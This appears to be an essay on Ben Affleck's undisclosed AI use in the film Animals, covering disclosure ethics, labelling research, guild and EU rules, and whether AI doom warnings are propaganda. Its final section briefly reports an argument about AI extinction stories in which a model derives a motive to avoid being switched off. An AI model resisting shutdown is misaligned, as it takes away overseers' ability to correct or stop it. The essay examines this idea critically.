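Affleck came closest to a reply when he told The Hollywood Reporter that film-makers shouldn't "abjure this technology and allow others to take it and dominate it", because that would weaken them. On this view, the technology is coming anyway, so performers are better off if companies that have signed with the guilds own it.

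This argument is somewhat persuasive for actors. The contract that ended their 2023 strike required consent and payment for digital replicas, and a guild can enforce a contract against Netflix much more easily than against a company that never signed one. Effects artists benefit much less, because most of them don't belong to any of the guilds he has in mind, and they would be no better off losing a job to Netflix's software than to Google's.

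Affleck's sale of the company also gave control to Netflix, and it is unclear that film-makers gained any. FutureParty expects rival studios to rush to build their own tools, so adopting the technology to keep it under responsible control may spread it faster. The argument that "if we don't, someone worse will" could also excuse almost any use of AI. It gives film-makers a reason to take part, but they would still need the other conditions to decide which uses to refuse.

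### Deciding when the software proposes the image

If the software returns six versions of the husband listening at the kitchen table and the director picks the fourth, the director has made a real decision. Directors choose among takes, costumes and drafts of an effect every day without having made any of them. Govaere quotes Affleck as saying, "Art is knowing when to stop." A director who rejects all six versions and keeps the shot on the wife is exercising that kind of judgment.

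The director has a poorer choice if all six options are versions of the usual thing. Affleck's complaint that AI writing is average may apply to images too, although training on the film's own footage should help. The director can also choose better if they knew what the shot was for before seeing the options. Govaere worries that cheap corrections will encourage people to postpone such decisions, which they used to make on set.

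That shift matters because the "artists" on a film are several people, whose creative decisions can conflict. If a cinematographer lights a kitchen dimly, a director or producer can now brighten it months later, after the cinematographer has left. Colourists and effects artists could always make some of these changes, but the cost limited them.

Netflix's content chief, Bela Bajaria, promised that artists would have "the power to decide how their films and shows are made", and the tools are officially optional. Affleck can easily decline them, but a first-time director may not be able to if the budget is already based on the savings from using them. The tools are optional in practice only if productions that decline them get the same money and schedule.

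### What an outsider can check about *Animals*

The condition about the guilds is the easiest to verify, because Netflix's contracts with them are public. There is also reasonable evidence on control. Affleck talked to Chitwood about Netflix's "lack of notes" (notes are executives' requests for changes). An artist evidently had the final say, but this doesn't show how much influence the cinematographer or the other actors had.

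Viewers can't easily tell from watching the film whether it contains fake people or altered performances, because the better the work is, the less evidence it leaves on screen. The cast could say whether anyone changed their faces. The credits list the effects artists who worked on the film, but not those the production would have hired if it hadn't used AI.

The claim about training rests almost entirely on Affleck's word and his company's. The patents describe a design but not the contents of a dataset. InterPositive worked so quietly that one person who regularly deals with AI start-ups told TheWrap they had never heard of it, so few outsiders can have examined its methods. Affleck's long public silence about owning the company, which The Next Web (2026) also noted, shows that he will leave out a fact listeners would have wanted to know, though it doesn't make his account of the training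 false.

Netflix could settle most of this without telling audiences anything. It could show the actors' guild, in confidence, the training records and a list of the shots in which AI altered a performer.

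## Whether a filmmaker should say where AI was used

A confidential list of shots would inform only the actors' guild about the use of AI in *Animals*. Affleck thinks viewers are better off not knowing. His main argument for naming no uses of AI in the film is his comparison with a magician, which justifies some kinds of silence much better than others.

### Lying, concealing and declining to answer

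Philosophers usually define lying as saying something you believe is false so that someone else will believe it. Misleading someone means using true statements to get them to believe something false. Concealing a fact means keeping other people from discovering it, and often from suspecting there is anything to discover. Someone who declines to answer withholds the details but lets the listener know they exist.

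Affleck concealed InterPositive for years while commenting publicly on AI. At Screentime he only declined to say where AI was used. This is easier to defend, because people who know a film contains AI can ask more questions or watch something else.

He also disclosed slightly more than most reports suggested. Celebitchy's *Ben Affleck used AI ‘for lots of things’ in ‘Animals’* (2026) reproduces a longer version of the quotation from Deadline, in which he says AI let the production move faster in some cases, "really mostly in post-production", and do things it otherwise couldn't have done. The detail about post-production therefore came from Affleck himself, not only from reporters' paraphrases. In the same answer he says that the film "doesn't have visual effects". That can't be literally true, since changing the picture with software after shooting is a visual effect. He presumably meant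 that there are no spaceships or monsters, but a listener could easily conclude that AI had hardly changed the picture.

The director Adam Shankman chose his words more carefully when he defended his film *Stop! That! Train!* *AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026) recounts that an early reviewer had written that some shots looked like AI and that the credits named a company called Acme AI for the visual effects. Shankman answered that the film had "ZERO shots conceived by AI" and that every shot "was made by human hands". Software can generate a shot that a person conceived, and a person still operates the software, so the statement could be true of a film full of AI. It could also be the honest reply of a director whose effects artists used AI only to trace outlines, and the wording doesn't show which is the case.

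A filmmaker can tell people only that a film contains AI, or can also tell them which shots contain it and what the software did there. Either disclosure can come before or after people watch the film. Affleck disclosed the use of AI nine days before *Animals* came out but withheld the specifics. He could have said something in between, such as how many seconds of the film contain AI, or whether anyone had altered an actor's face.

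### The magician argument

Affleck's magician spoils his own show by revealing the hidden rabbit before he starts. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A film depends on an illusion of reality.
2. Viewers who know how the film-makers produced a shot lose the illusion.
3. A film-maker may withhold whatever would spoil the work.

It follows that a film-maker may withhold where the AI is.

The first premise is true only in a weak sense. Viewers of *Animals* know that Ben Affleck isn't running for mayor of Los Angeles and that kidnappers haven't taken his son, but if the film is good, they stop thinking about this for two hours. Magic is different because much of the pleasure is in wondering how the magician did the trick, and an explanation takes that away. Few people watch a thriller to puzzle over how the background behind an actor was made. A director might fairly reply that viewers are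 easily distracted, and that someone who is thinking about software has stopped worrying about the kidnapped son.

The comparison also supports general disclosure more than Affleck may have intended. People who buy a ticket to a magic show know the magician will deceive them and agree to it. Film audiences know that films contain effects, but they may not expect AI in a domestic drama with no obvious tricks.

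Effects breakdowns are evidence against the second premise. For decades, studios have published these short videos, which strip a finished shot back to the actor, the green screen and the bare set. People watch them for fun and then happily watch the films again. But breakdowns usually come out after the film, and Affleck's magician confesses before the show. So the premise may justify a delay, but it is no argument against a note in the closing credits or an interview once people have had a chance to watch. On the day *Animals* came out, TheWrap published its interview with Affleck about what he used AI for, so he may agree.

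Affleck also replies, in remarks reprinted in *Ben Affleck explains his 'simple' approach to AI*, that an effect is already "ruined" if viewers can identify it. This is a sound rule of craft, but it concerns what shows on the screen. A viewer may have read that a shot contains AI and still see nothing wrong with it. The remark supports his case for secrecy only if knowing about an effect makes people more likely to notice it.

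There is some evidence that looking for AI changes how people watch a video. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eye movements of 40 people watching five-second clips, half of them real and half generated by Google's video model Veo 3.1. Each participant first watched 20 clips normally and described each one in a sentence, then watched 20 more and tried to say which were AI. In one AI clip, a burning stick pops a balloon while a stick on the apparatus beside it turns into two. People watching normally looked mostly at the balloon, while those looking for AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the faulty stick.

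A viewer who is checking how a scene was made has stopped following it, so this supports Affleck's second premise. The support is limited because the researchers told people to look for AI, a much stronger prompt than an actor's remark at a conference. Every participant also did this task second, when practice or tiredness could have changed how they watched, and the clips contained no recognisable people.

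The same experiment counts against the way Affleck handled *Animals*. The hunters were right only 66 percent of the time, and they took about 31 percent of the real clips for AI. A suspicious viewer who has heard that the film uses AI somewhere has a reason to search every scene, and will probably mistake some real footage for AI. Kerry Washington could lose credit for a look she really gave. If Affleck had named the kinds of shot that used AI, he would have limited the search to those.

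*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that Jakesch and colleagues found a related effect with text. They showed people human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when readers believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. Viewers face a similar mixture when a film uses AI in places the filmmaker hasn't identified.

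The third premise works well for plot twists. Filmmakers hide a twist so that viewers discover it at the right moment, when the film reveals it. A film doesn't normally reveal its use of AI, so viewers never find out unless somebody tells them separately.

Learning how a work was made can spoil it in two ways. It can distract people, as a rumour about an actor's wig might, or disappoint them because they cared who made it and were wrong about who did. A collector who learns that her Vermeer is a forgery is disappointed even though the painting hasn't changed. Suppose a viewer admires the way an actor's face falls when he hears the kidnapper's voice, but software supplied the expression. A filmmaker who stays silent leaves her with a false belief about the actor, which is harder to justify than staying silent to keep her absorbed in the story.

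Affleck could reply that artists have never owed the public an account of their methods. Novelists don't mark the sentences an editor rewrote, and few viewers could say which falls a stunt double took. This is a good argument against having to list the shots that used AI, but a weaker one against general disclosure. Novelists often thank their editors in the book, and films name their stunt performers in the credits, which tell people who did what without interrupting the story.

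The argument therefore gives Affleck a reasonable case for saying little about particular shots until people have seen the film. It gives him no reason to stay silent afterwards. Nor does it explain why he couldn't say beforehand that nobody had altered an actor's face, if that is true, since the news would spoil nothing. (A director who answers that question only when the answer is reassuring will give himself away the first time he refuses.)

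### What labels do to trust and enjoyment

A filmmaker might have a more practical reason to stay silent, since people judge the same work more harshly once they know AI was used. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly outside film.

The best-known evidence on trust comes from Schilke and Reimann (2025), who ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants trusted people less when those people disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust in graphic designers fell by 20 percent, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The effect was smaller among participants who liked technology, but it didn't disappear. The researchers think trust falls because people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work looks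 less legitimate when its maker admits using AI.

Yet Schilke and Reimann (2025) report in *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, their summary for general readers, that trust fell most when someone used AI without saying so and others found out later. AI use in a film is hard to keep secret, because dozens of people work on the effects and many of them talk to the trade press. By making a general disclosure, Affleck accepted the smaller loss of trust and protected himself against the larger one, at least over whether he had used AI at all.

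These experiments fit Affleck's case imperfectly, because viewers don't rely on a thriller the way an investor relies on an analyst's work. The findings are more relevant to his assurances about training data and performers, which the public has to take on trust, than to whether people will enjoy the film.

Experiments on art measure something closer to enjoyment. Researchers typically show everyone the same works and change only what they say about who made them. In *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, 92 people judged a set of artworks. Those who believed humans had made them gave an average rating of 5.12, against 4.47 among those who believed AI had. *Where does the bias begin?* found a smaller gap in how interesting people thought the pictures were, 4.90 against 4.67. The researchers also gave some viewers verbal cues to a picture's meaning, which raised interest by more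 than twice as much as the AI label lowered it. A director who explains what a shot is for might therefore raise viewers' interest by more than the AI label reduces it.

The effect extends to feeling and imagination. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes five experiments with more than 1,500 participants. In the first, research assistants showed visitors at two large art museums paintings of miners, garment workers and disaster survivors, all AI-generated. People felt less empathy when they thought AI had made the pictures. In *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories to the same music when the researchers credited it to AI. A filmmaker has reason to worry about that result, because viewers of a thriller keep guessing what the characters think and what the director wants them to notice.

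Studies of fiction have produced conflicting results. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) conducted 16 experiments on creative writing between March 2023 and June 2024, and readers consistently thought less of a text when they believed AI had helped to write it. According to *The authenticity penalty* (2026), a summary for publishers, readers seem to have reacted this way because the writing felt less authentic, and several attempts to reduce the penalty failed. *Know Your Author* (2026) tested 254 readers and found that an AI label had no reliable effect on how they rated two short stories. Readers did assume that the AI-labelled story had taken far less time to write, and those who assumed less time tended to enjoy it less. That experiment was too small to rule out a modest penalty, and it used only two uplifting stories, so the larger body of work deserves more weight. The finding about effort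 still matters for *Animals*, because viewers who hear "AI" may assume the work took little effort, and a specific account of months spent filming training footage and correcting shots might change their minds.

Studies of film and video are fewer and more reassuring. *The Reel Deal*, a randomised experiment with 500 participants, tested film pitches for which AI had written the synopsis and chosen the director and cast, and found no discernible bias against them. The participants, all in the United States, rated how much they expected to enjoy each film and how likely they were to watch it, as the researchers explained in ScreenHub's *Generative AI use won’t stop films from winning an Oscar*. But a pitch contains no acting, and people may not mind an AI-generated idea because they assume that humans will film it.

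MediaScience, a research company, tested AI labels on video advertisements and concluded that they did no harm if the advertisement was good, according to TV Technology's *Study*. The advertising industry would welcome that conclusion, which is a reason to treat it with some caution. Sixty percent of respondents felt a strong need for a label when AI generates human beings, and 45 percent when it generates voices. This fits what people say about films. In a YouGov poll of British adults that Hannan cites, 48 percent thought it acceptable for film-makers to use AI and 39 percent did not. Majorities accepted it for dubbing and visual effects, but respondents were far less willing to accept it for creating new characters or footage, or for replacing actors.

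The Reality Bending Lab has designed an experiment closer to Affleck's situation. Its researchers plan to show silent film clips, all by human film-makers, to viewers including media professionals, and to describe some of the clips as AI-generated. But those labels would credit AI with the whole clip, whereas in *Animals* actors performed and AI altered some of the result. Most of the studies on art and fiction have the same limitation, so they probably overstate how much an accurate label would hurt him.

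*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested partial use of AI in news and compared general notices with detailed ones. The researchers recruited 40 people and excluded six who had missed the notices, leaving 34. Everyone first read articles with no notice. One group then read articles with a single line about AI, and the other read articles with a paragraph on what the AI had done, how humans had checked it and where to report errors. Half said they would subscribe to the fictional outlet when there was no notice, compared with 44 percent after the single line and 28 percent after the paragraph.

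Two thirds of the participants said they preferred the detailed notice, even though it had made them less trusting as a group, so the result supports Affleck's choice of a single line less than it first appears to. Most of those who preferred the short notice wanted to be able to get more detail on request. The sample is small, and the drop in subscriptions was statistically clear only for articles that AI had largely written. The detailed notices also contained corporate reassurance about "transparency and responsible innovation", which might have put readers off. For a film, the arrangement these readers wanted would be a line in the credits and an effects breakdown online.

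The timing of disclosure has been studied less. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* reports two experiments, with 325 and 371 participants, in which people viewed Instagram profiles and learned early or late how much of the content was AI. The Copenhagen Business School's account of the study, *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, explains that people may feel deceived if they discover late that something was entirely AI-generated. They react differently to material that AI only enhanced, because the human contribution is still plain. If that carries over to film, Affleck can safely wait until after the viewing to mention that AI relit a kitchen, but waiting to mention that it invented a close-up would be riskier.

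### *The Brutalist*, Boyle and Serkis

During the awards campaign for *The Brutalist*, its editor, Dávid Jancsó, told a technology publication that the production had used voice software from a company called Respeecher. Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones, who are native English speakers, had to speak some lines in Hungarian. Jancsó, who speaks Hungarian, recorded his own voice, and the software used the recording to adjust the actors' accents, according to Hannan.

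Nobody lied, as far as the published accounts show, and the film-makers may never have thought of the AI use as a secret. But many people learned of it from a controversy, which feels much like an exposure even when a crew member volunteered the facts. Affleck's test of a good effect doesn't address the critics' complaint. The accents worked on screen, and the critics objected because they had credited Brody and Jones with every sound they heard. A sentence in the press notes saying that software had corrected some Hungarian vowels would have answered most of that objection without spoiling the film. The disclosure didn't ruin the film either, which won three Oscars from ten nominations, including best actor for Brody.

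*Everything Everywhere All at Once* was made with Runway software that automated rotoscoping, and Hannan notes that the film largely escaped criticism. Its timing may have helped, since it came out in March 2022, before ChatGPT made people wary. But tracing an outline doesn't change what an actor did, and few viewers would probably feel cheated by it today. Celebitchy compares Affleck's film with *The Brutalist* and accuses him of "playing fast and loose" with where he used AI. The comparison is fair only if he altered performances, and because he has refused to say whether he did, viewers still have reason to suspect it.

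Danny Boyle said how much AI he used, "about 30 seconds" according to GamesRadar+, but not where he used it. A viewer can't identify any AI shot from that figure, so the illusion Affleck wants to protect is safe, yet she knows that at least 99 percent of a feature-length film is free of AI. Boyle's example shows that the magician argument can't justify withholding the amount. However, the figure doesn't tell viewers what the AI was used to make, and thirty seconds of drifting smoke is very different from thirty seconds of an actor's invented grief. It also depends on what he counts, since a director who leaves out AI rotoscoping could honestly report a low number.

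Andy Serkis said that AI does "some of the de-aging" in *The Hunt for Gollum*, which gives the kind of use but not the amount. In practice this is close to a specific disclosure, since anybody who knows an actor's real age can see which shots he means. It carries little risk for him, because viewers already know that a man in his eighties doesn't look fifty and will accept that some process was at work. He also volunteered the use that people care about most, the alteration of a performer's face. The audience still can't tell whether the software changed only the skin or also the expression.

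Affleck could have combined the two approaches by giving a rough total and a list of the kinds of work AI did, without revealing how he achieved any particular effect. Hannan proposes something similar for the whole industry. The Motion Picture Association, which already rates films by age, would add a rating for AI, with a low tier for films that use it only on repetitive tasks and a higher one for films with generated images or sequences. The scheme would need an agreed way of counting and someone to check what the studios report. It would also reduce an unfairness in voluntary disclosure. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* summarises research which found that when only some items carry a warning, people trust the others more. As more directors follow Boyle and Serkis, audiences will assume that a film without a disclosure has no AI in it, which will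 benefit directors who use AI and don't say so.

### Whom the rules require film-makers to tell

Most of the existing rules oblige film-makers to tell each other, or their employer, and leave the audience out.

Affleck shot *Animals* before the actors' and writers' contracts that ended the 2023 strikes expired in the middle of 2026, so those contracts are the most relevant to it. Under the actors' contract, a producer needs a performer's consent to make a digital replica of them, and must give a reasonably specific description of how the production will use it. The producer also needs consent to alter a performance digitally, unless it remains substantially as the actor gave it. Ordinary adjustments to colour, timing, clarity and continuity are exempt. A producer who wants a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play must notify the union and bargain over it. So if software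 gave someone in *Animals* a reaction they never performed, that person should have known, and the extras should have known about any replicas of themselves.

Under the writers' contract, a studio has to tell a writer when material it hands over contains AI-generated text. Affleck wrote *Animals* with Connor O. McIntyre and Billy Ray, and the rule would have applied only if someone had given them an AI-generated outline or draft. Neither contract gives viewers a right to be told about AI use.

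Since August 2025, Netflix's guidelines have required production partners to tell their contact at the company about any intended use of generative AI. Low-risk uses may need nothing more. Partners need written approval in advance if the generated material will appear in the finished film or if the work involves a performer's likeness. Affleck's studio made *Animals* for Netflix, so the guidance almost certainly covered the later work on it, and Netflix presumably has at least an outline of what he declined to tell Bloomberg. The policy is internal, so Netflix can keep that information private.

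The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, says AI neither helps nor harms a film's chances, according to a ScreenHub headline. Hannan reports that the Academy has since clarified that acting awards are only for roles that humans demonstrably performed, and that it will look into how a film used generative AI and to what extent humans authored it. The Academy could look into *Animals*, which opened in some cinemas, but only if Netflix enters it. Even then, the Academy's members would learn the answers before the public, which might never learn them.

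The European Union's rule is the only one of these that gives viewers a right to know. Most of Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*. *Animals* came out on 9 October and streams in Europe. The Act also covers companies outside the EU when people inside it use their AI systems' output, so an American production isn't exempt.

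Under one duty in Article 50, companies that provide generative AI systems must put a machine-readable mark on the output. Providers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. If that grace period covers a tool that Netflix keeps for its own productions, the duty took effect too late for *Animals* but applies to whatever Netflix makes with the tool next. Much post-production work would need no mark anyway, because the European Commission (2026) exempts noise reduction, minor colour correction and ordinary lightening or darkening in its guidelines of 20 July. The guidelines do require marks for substantial changes to a face, realistic video of events that never happened, and lighting so extreme that it alters the meaning of the picture.

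The other duty falls on whoever uses the system professionally, here the filmmakers. They must disclose to the audience any "deep fake", which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated image, sound or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so an invented kitchen wall might count, though a dragon would not. The duty applies even if nobody intended to deceive.

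Whether a thriller can contain a deep fake depends mostly on how "authentic" is defined. The European Commission takes an audience's expectations into account, and viewers don't expect the story of *Animals* to be true. But the Commission also counts whether real people were involved, and how they actually behaved, as part of authenticity. Viewers know that Affleck is only playing a frightened father, but they believe the expressions on his face are his own. On this reading, AI that invented an actor's expression would probably meet the definition of a deep fake, while AI that cleaned up a background probably wouldn't.

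But if a deep fake belongs to an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", the film-makers need only disclose that such material exists, in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". This legal text appears in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to compliance. The rule is very close to Affleck's position. European lawmakers accepted that an explanation can spoil a work and concluded that the public should be told that AI was used, but not necessarily where. The Code also encourages signatories to add an optional second layer, which viewers can open to see what the software changed, for instance that it altered a face.

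The Commission interprets the artistic categories strictly, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. A kidnapping thriller with famous actors should qualify easily. *The American Experiment*, a documentary with AI-made crowds and battles, may qualify less easily, because viewers could reasonably assume its pictures show how the eighteenth century looked.

Article 50 is stricter than Affleck on timing. People must have the information no later than their first exposure to the material, so a note in the closing credits or an interview read the next day would come too late. If *Animals* contains a deep fake in the legal sense, a short line on the film's Netflix page or before the opening scene would probably be enough. Affleck's remarks at Screentime had roughly the right content for such a line, but he made them to a conference audience in Los Angeles, and a viewer in France may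 never have heard of them.

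## What it means to call a prediction propaganda

At Screentime, Affleck was guarded about *Animals* but readily called predictions of extinction and mass job loss "propaganda". He could have meant that the predictions are false, that somebody is spreading them for gain, or that they frighten people out of thinking clearly. Only the first would be a reason to expect AI to be harmless, and most scholars of propaganda don't define it as necessarily false.

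### Four definitions and three criteria

The word "propaganda" hasn't always been an insult. The publicist Edward Bernays, in *Propaganda* (1928), called the "conscious and intelligent manipulation of the organized habits and opinions of the masses" an important part of democratic life. Harold Lasswell, a political scientist who studied the propaganda of the First World War, defined it in 1927 as "the management of collective attitudes by the manipulation of significant symbols", according to *What is Propaganda?*, a list of 17 scholarly definitions. He later wrote that, as a tool, it is "no more moral or immoral than a pump handle" (quoted by the USC Center on Public Diplomacy). In this neutral sense, a vaccination campaign is also propaganda, and calling doom predictions propaganda would not discredit them.

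Later writers were more hostile. The French social theorist Jacques Ellul, writing in the 1960s, defined propaganda as a set of methods that an organised group uses to get a mass of people to take part in its actions, or at least go along with them. *Propaganda*, a handbook chapter by Quaranto and Stanley, quotes him as saying that it must "short-circuit all thought and decision".

The philosopher Jason Stanley, one of the two writers of that chapter, had already published a book on the subject in 2015. There he defined propaganda as speech that involves "political, economic, aesthetic, or rational ideals, mobilized for a political purpose", according to The New Rambler's *Not Your Grandfather's Propaganda*. He is most interested in the "undermining" kind, in which someone appeals to an ideal in order to pursue a goal that conflicts with it, such as starting a war of conquest in the name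 of humanity. An AI company would fit if it talked about safety in order to be left alone to build faster. (The list of 17 gives Stanley a different definition, about manipulating the rational will to close off debate. Bookforum's *Thought Policing* reports that he brings that one up in order to reject it.)

These definitions differ, but three criteria recur in them and in the others on the list: an organised source is trying to persuade a large audience, it has an interest in the outcome, and its method bypasses people's judgement. Bernays and Lasswell leave out the third criterion, but Randal Marlin, writing in 2013, considers it essential, saying that propaganda has to "circumvent or suppress an individual's adequately informed, rational, reflective judgment". Affleck was plainly using the word as a criticism, which *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* takes to be its main sense today, so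 it is fair to test his claim against all three criteria.

Quaranto and Stanley call it a misconception that propaganda must be false. Lenin and Goebbels both recommended true statements, which audiences find harder to reject. In Stanley's example, a non-Muslim American politician announces, "There are Muslims among us," a true statement meant to frighten people. On Stanley's account, a propagandist may also sincerely believe the claim, as Zeman explains in a review of his book. Ellul described a "rational propaganda" made up entirely of facts and statistics. He thought that most listeners can't assess the figures and soon forget them, but keep the feeling that the figures gave them.

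The predictions could therefore be propaganda, as Affleck says, and still come true. A few theorists set a stricter test. Sheryl Tuttle Ross requires propaganda to be "epistemically defective", meaning either false or badly connected to any reason for believing it. But even on her account, the fault may lie in one speaker's reasons, and another speaker may have better reasons for the same prediction.

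### Five ways to announce a hurricane

Suppose people in a coastal town hear that a hurricane will arrive on Friday. If the forecaster misread the pressure chart, the warning is an error. If it comes from a television station that calls every storm the storm of the century, it is hype, which is exaggeration with or without a plan behind it. If a hardware shop prints it on a poster above the price of plywood, it is advertising, and everyone can see the shop's interest. A woman who warns her neighbours after watching her barometer fall is sincerely alarmed, and she can show them the barometer.

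Suppose the plywood manufacturers pay for a "Citizens' Storm Council", which broadcasts pictures of flooded houses and never mentions a forecast. The broadcasts are propaganda by all three criteria, and they are also covert, because the audience doesn't know the manufacturers are behind them. Ivy Lee, a founder of public relations, thought hiding the source was the "essential evil" of propaganda.

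The hurricane may arrive on Friday in any of these cases, including the last.

The categories also overlap. A shopkeeper can be sincerely alarmed and still put up the poster, and much of the dispute over AI is about people in roughly his position.

### The case that doom sells

Companies can be propagandists. The textbook chapter *What Is Propaganda?*, by Jowett and O'Donnell, includes a corporation trying to improve its image among its examples of propagandists, alongside a terrorist network and a general exaggerating the size of his army. The companies that warn most prominently about AI also sell it, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, are preparing to sell shares to the public.

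The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, explains how warnings of doom might help AI companies justify the enormous sums invested in AI while its profits are still speculative. The companies need people to believe that they are building the most powerful technology in history, and a technology that could end the species sounds that powerful. If AI can wipe out civilisation, Serazio writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He thinks the warnings have this effect whether or not anyone intends it, and he accepts that the risks may be real.

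Richard Seymour is harsher. His essay first appeared in Jacobin as *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and then in other magazines, including Truthdig. In the version called *The extinction pitch* (Seymour, 2026), he borrows the term "criti-hype" from the scholar Lee Vinsel, who coined it for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour observes that apocalyptic claims haven't hurt the companies' valuations, and puts Anthropic's at $965 billion. He also explains why people keep building something they think might kill everyone. They treat the danger as a reason to continue, telling themselves that worse people will build it if conscientious people don't. Affleck defended film-makers' use of AI with much the same argument.

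The idea predates the current alarm about AI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* applied it to an essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who called the move to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history. Techdirt commented, "The paranoia is the marketing." Elon Musk's record also gives reason for suspicion. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a pause in developing more powerful AI, and by that July he had announced his own AI company.

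Alarm about AI may also lead to laws that suit established AI companies. If a government required $20 million worth of safety tests for every new model, Anthropic could easily pay, but a start-up with a dozen employees would have to close. Rules written for a future superintelligence might also leave the companies' current business unregulated. The standfirst of Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026), its version of Seymour's essay, makes this second complaint, saying that the industry uses the threat to "misdirect both opposition and regulation".

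Natasha Lennard's main concern is that doom predictions draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. In early September 2026, Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all urged a slowdown in AI development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were starting to ban AI from classrooms. She declines to guess what the executives believe, but argues that talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid discussing existing harms. Hanna and Bender made a similar argument earlier in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, and wanted policy to focus on stopping people from using the technology to hurt others.

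All this concerns the interests behind the warnings. Showing that the warnings bypass people's judgement is harder, and Seymour makes the most serious attempt. Engineers train a language model to make its predictions as accurate as possible, and for convenience they call this its "goal". In the extinction stories, he argues, that figure of speech becomes a real motive, from which the machine derives new ones, such as avoiding being switched off. An audience that doesn't notice the change in meaning has accepted the conclusion because of an ambiguity. Whether he is right about the machines is part of the dispute over extinction itself, but if he is, the stories rely on the sort of hidden assumption that Marlin says propaganda depends on.

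Ioan Marc Jones, writing for a campaign against AI, also blames the press in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026). He complains that journalists repeat round numbers, such as a 10 percent chance of extinction, and seldom ask where they come from. Ellul had a similar fear about statistics. Even if such a number is someone's careful estimate, most people could take nothing from it but fear.

The job forecast is an even better advertisement than the extinction forecast, because many employers would like software that does half of their office work, while no customer wants extinction. When someone who sells such software predicts that it will do this work, the prediction is close to a product description.

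### Critics with a different target

Lennard, Seymour and Jones would agree with Affleck that the extinction warnings are suspect, but they would agree with very little else he said. They think the companies are already doing damage and use the warnings to hide it. Lennard's examples include data centres and AI weapons. Jones mentions copyright theft, which Affleck also objects to, but Jones was writing for a group called Pull the Plug. A reader persuaded by them should trust the AI industry less.

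Affleck used the word "propaganda" to calm people down. In the sentence Fore quotes, he says people get past the propaganda once they try the tools. He is closer to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who wrote in an essay that it was "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom". Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, took this as a likely jab at Amodei.

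Zuckerberg's complaint counts against the view that the warnings are the industry's marketing plan, because he runs one of the largest AI companies and wants the warnings to stop. The industry clearly has no single message, which makes it less likely that the warnings come from one organised source. It could still be true that Anthropic in particular profits from alarm because it presents itself as the careful company.

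### What marketing explains badly

The fear is much older than the products. In 1951, when almost no computers were for sale, Alan Turing suggested that machines would eventually take control. Seymour himself notes that the fear helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015, so it can't have begun as advertising for OpenAI's products. But a company can use an existing fear to sell products, as advertisers did with the fear of germs.

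People outside the AI companies share the worry too. In 2023, hundreds of researchers, academics and executives signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose academic work underlies most modern AI. Hinton had worked for Google until that spring, but he resigned to speak more freely. Academics do want grants and attention, but neither man depended on chatbot sales. This makes it hard to accept the claim in the standfirst of Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the story.

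The marketing theory is even harder to apply to Jacob Coxon. On 8 September 2026, he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

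In *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, Madison Mills (2026) asked Coxon what he stood to gain. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares, so he left with none. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI and may profit a little if talk of doom raises the value of every AI company, though publicly accusing OpenAI of recklessness would be a strange way to try to make money from them.

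Coxon's decision to give up shares is good evidence that he means what he says, but weaker evidence that he is right, since people have made greater sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the race would push companies into cutting corners. Jones complains that Coxon gave no evidence and little detail about how the end would come. That is a fair criticism of a warning that relies so heavily on what insiders believe, although an insider is the right person to ask about those beliefs.

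Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, agreed with Coxon but stayed in his job. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said the company had no plan yet and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger presumably gains if Anthropic prospers, but a company that sells itself as the careful one would hardly choose to advertise that it hasn't worked out how to prevent human extinction.

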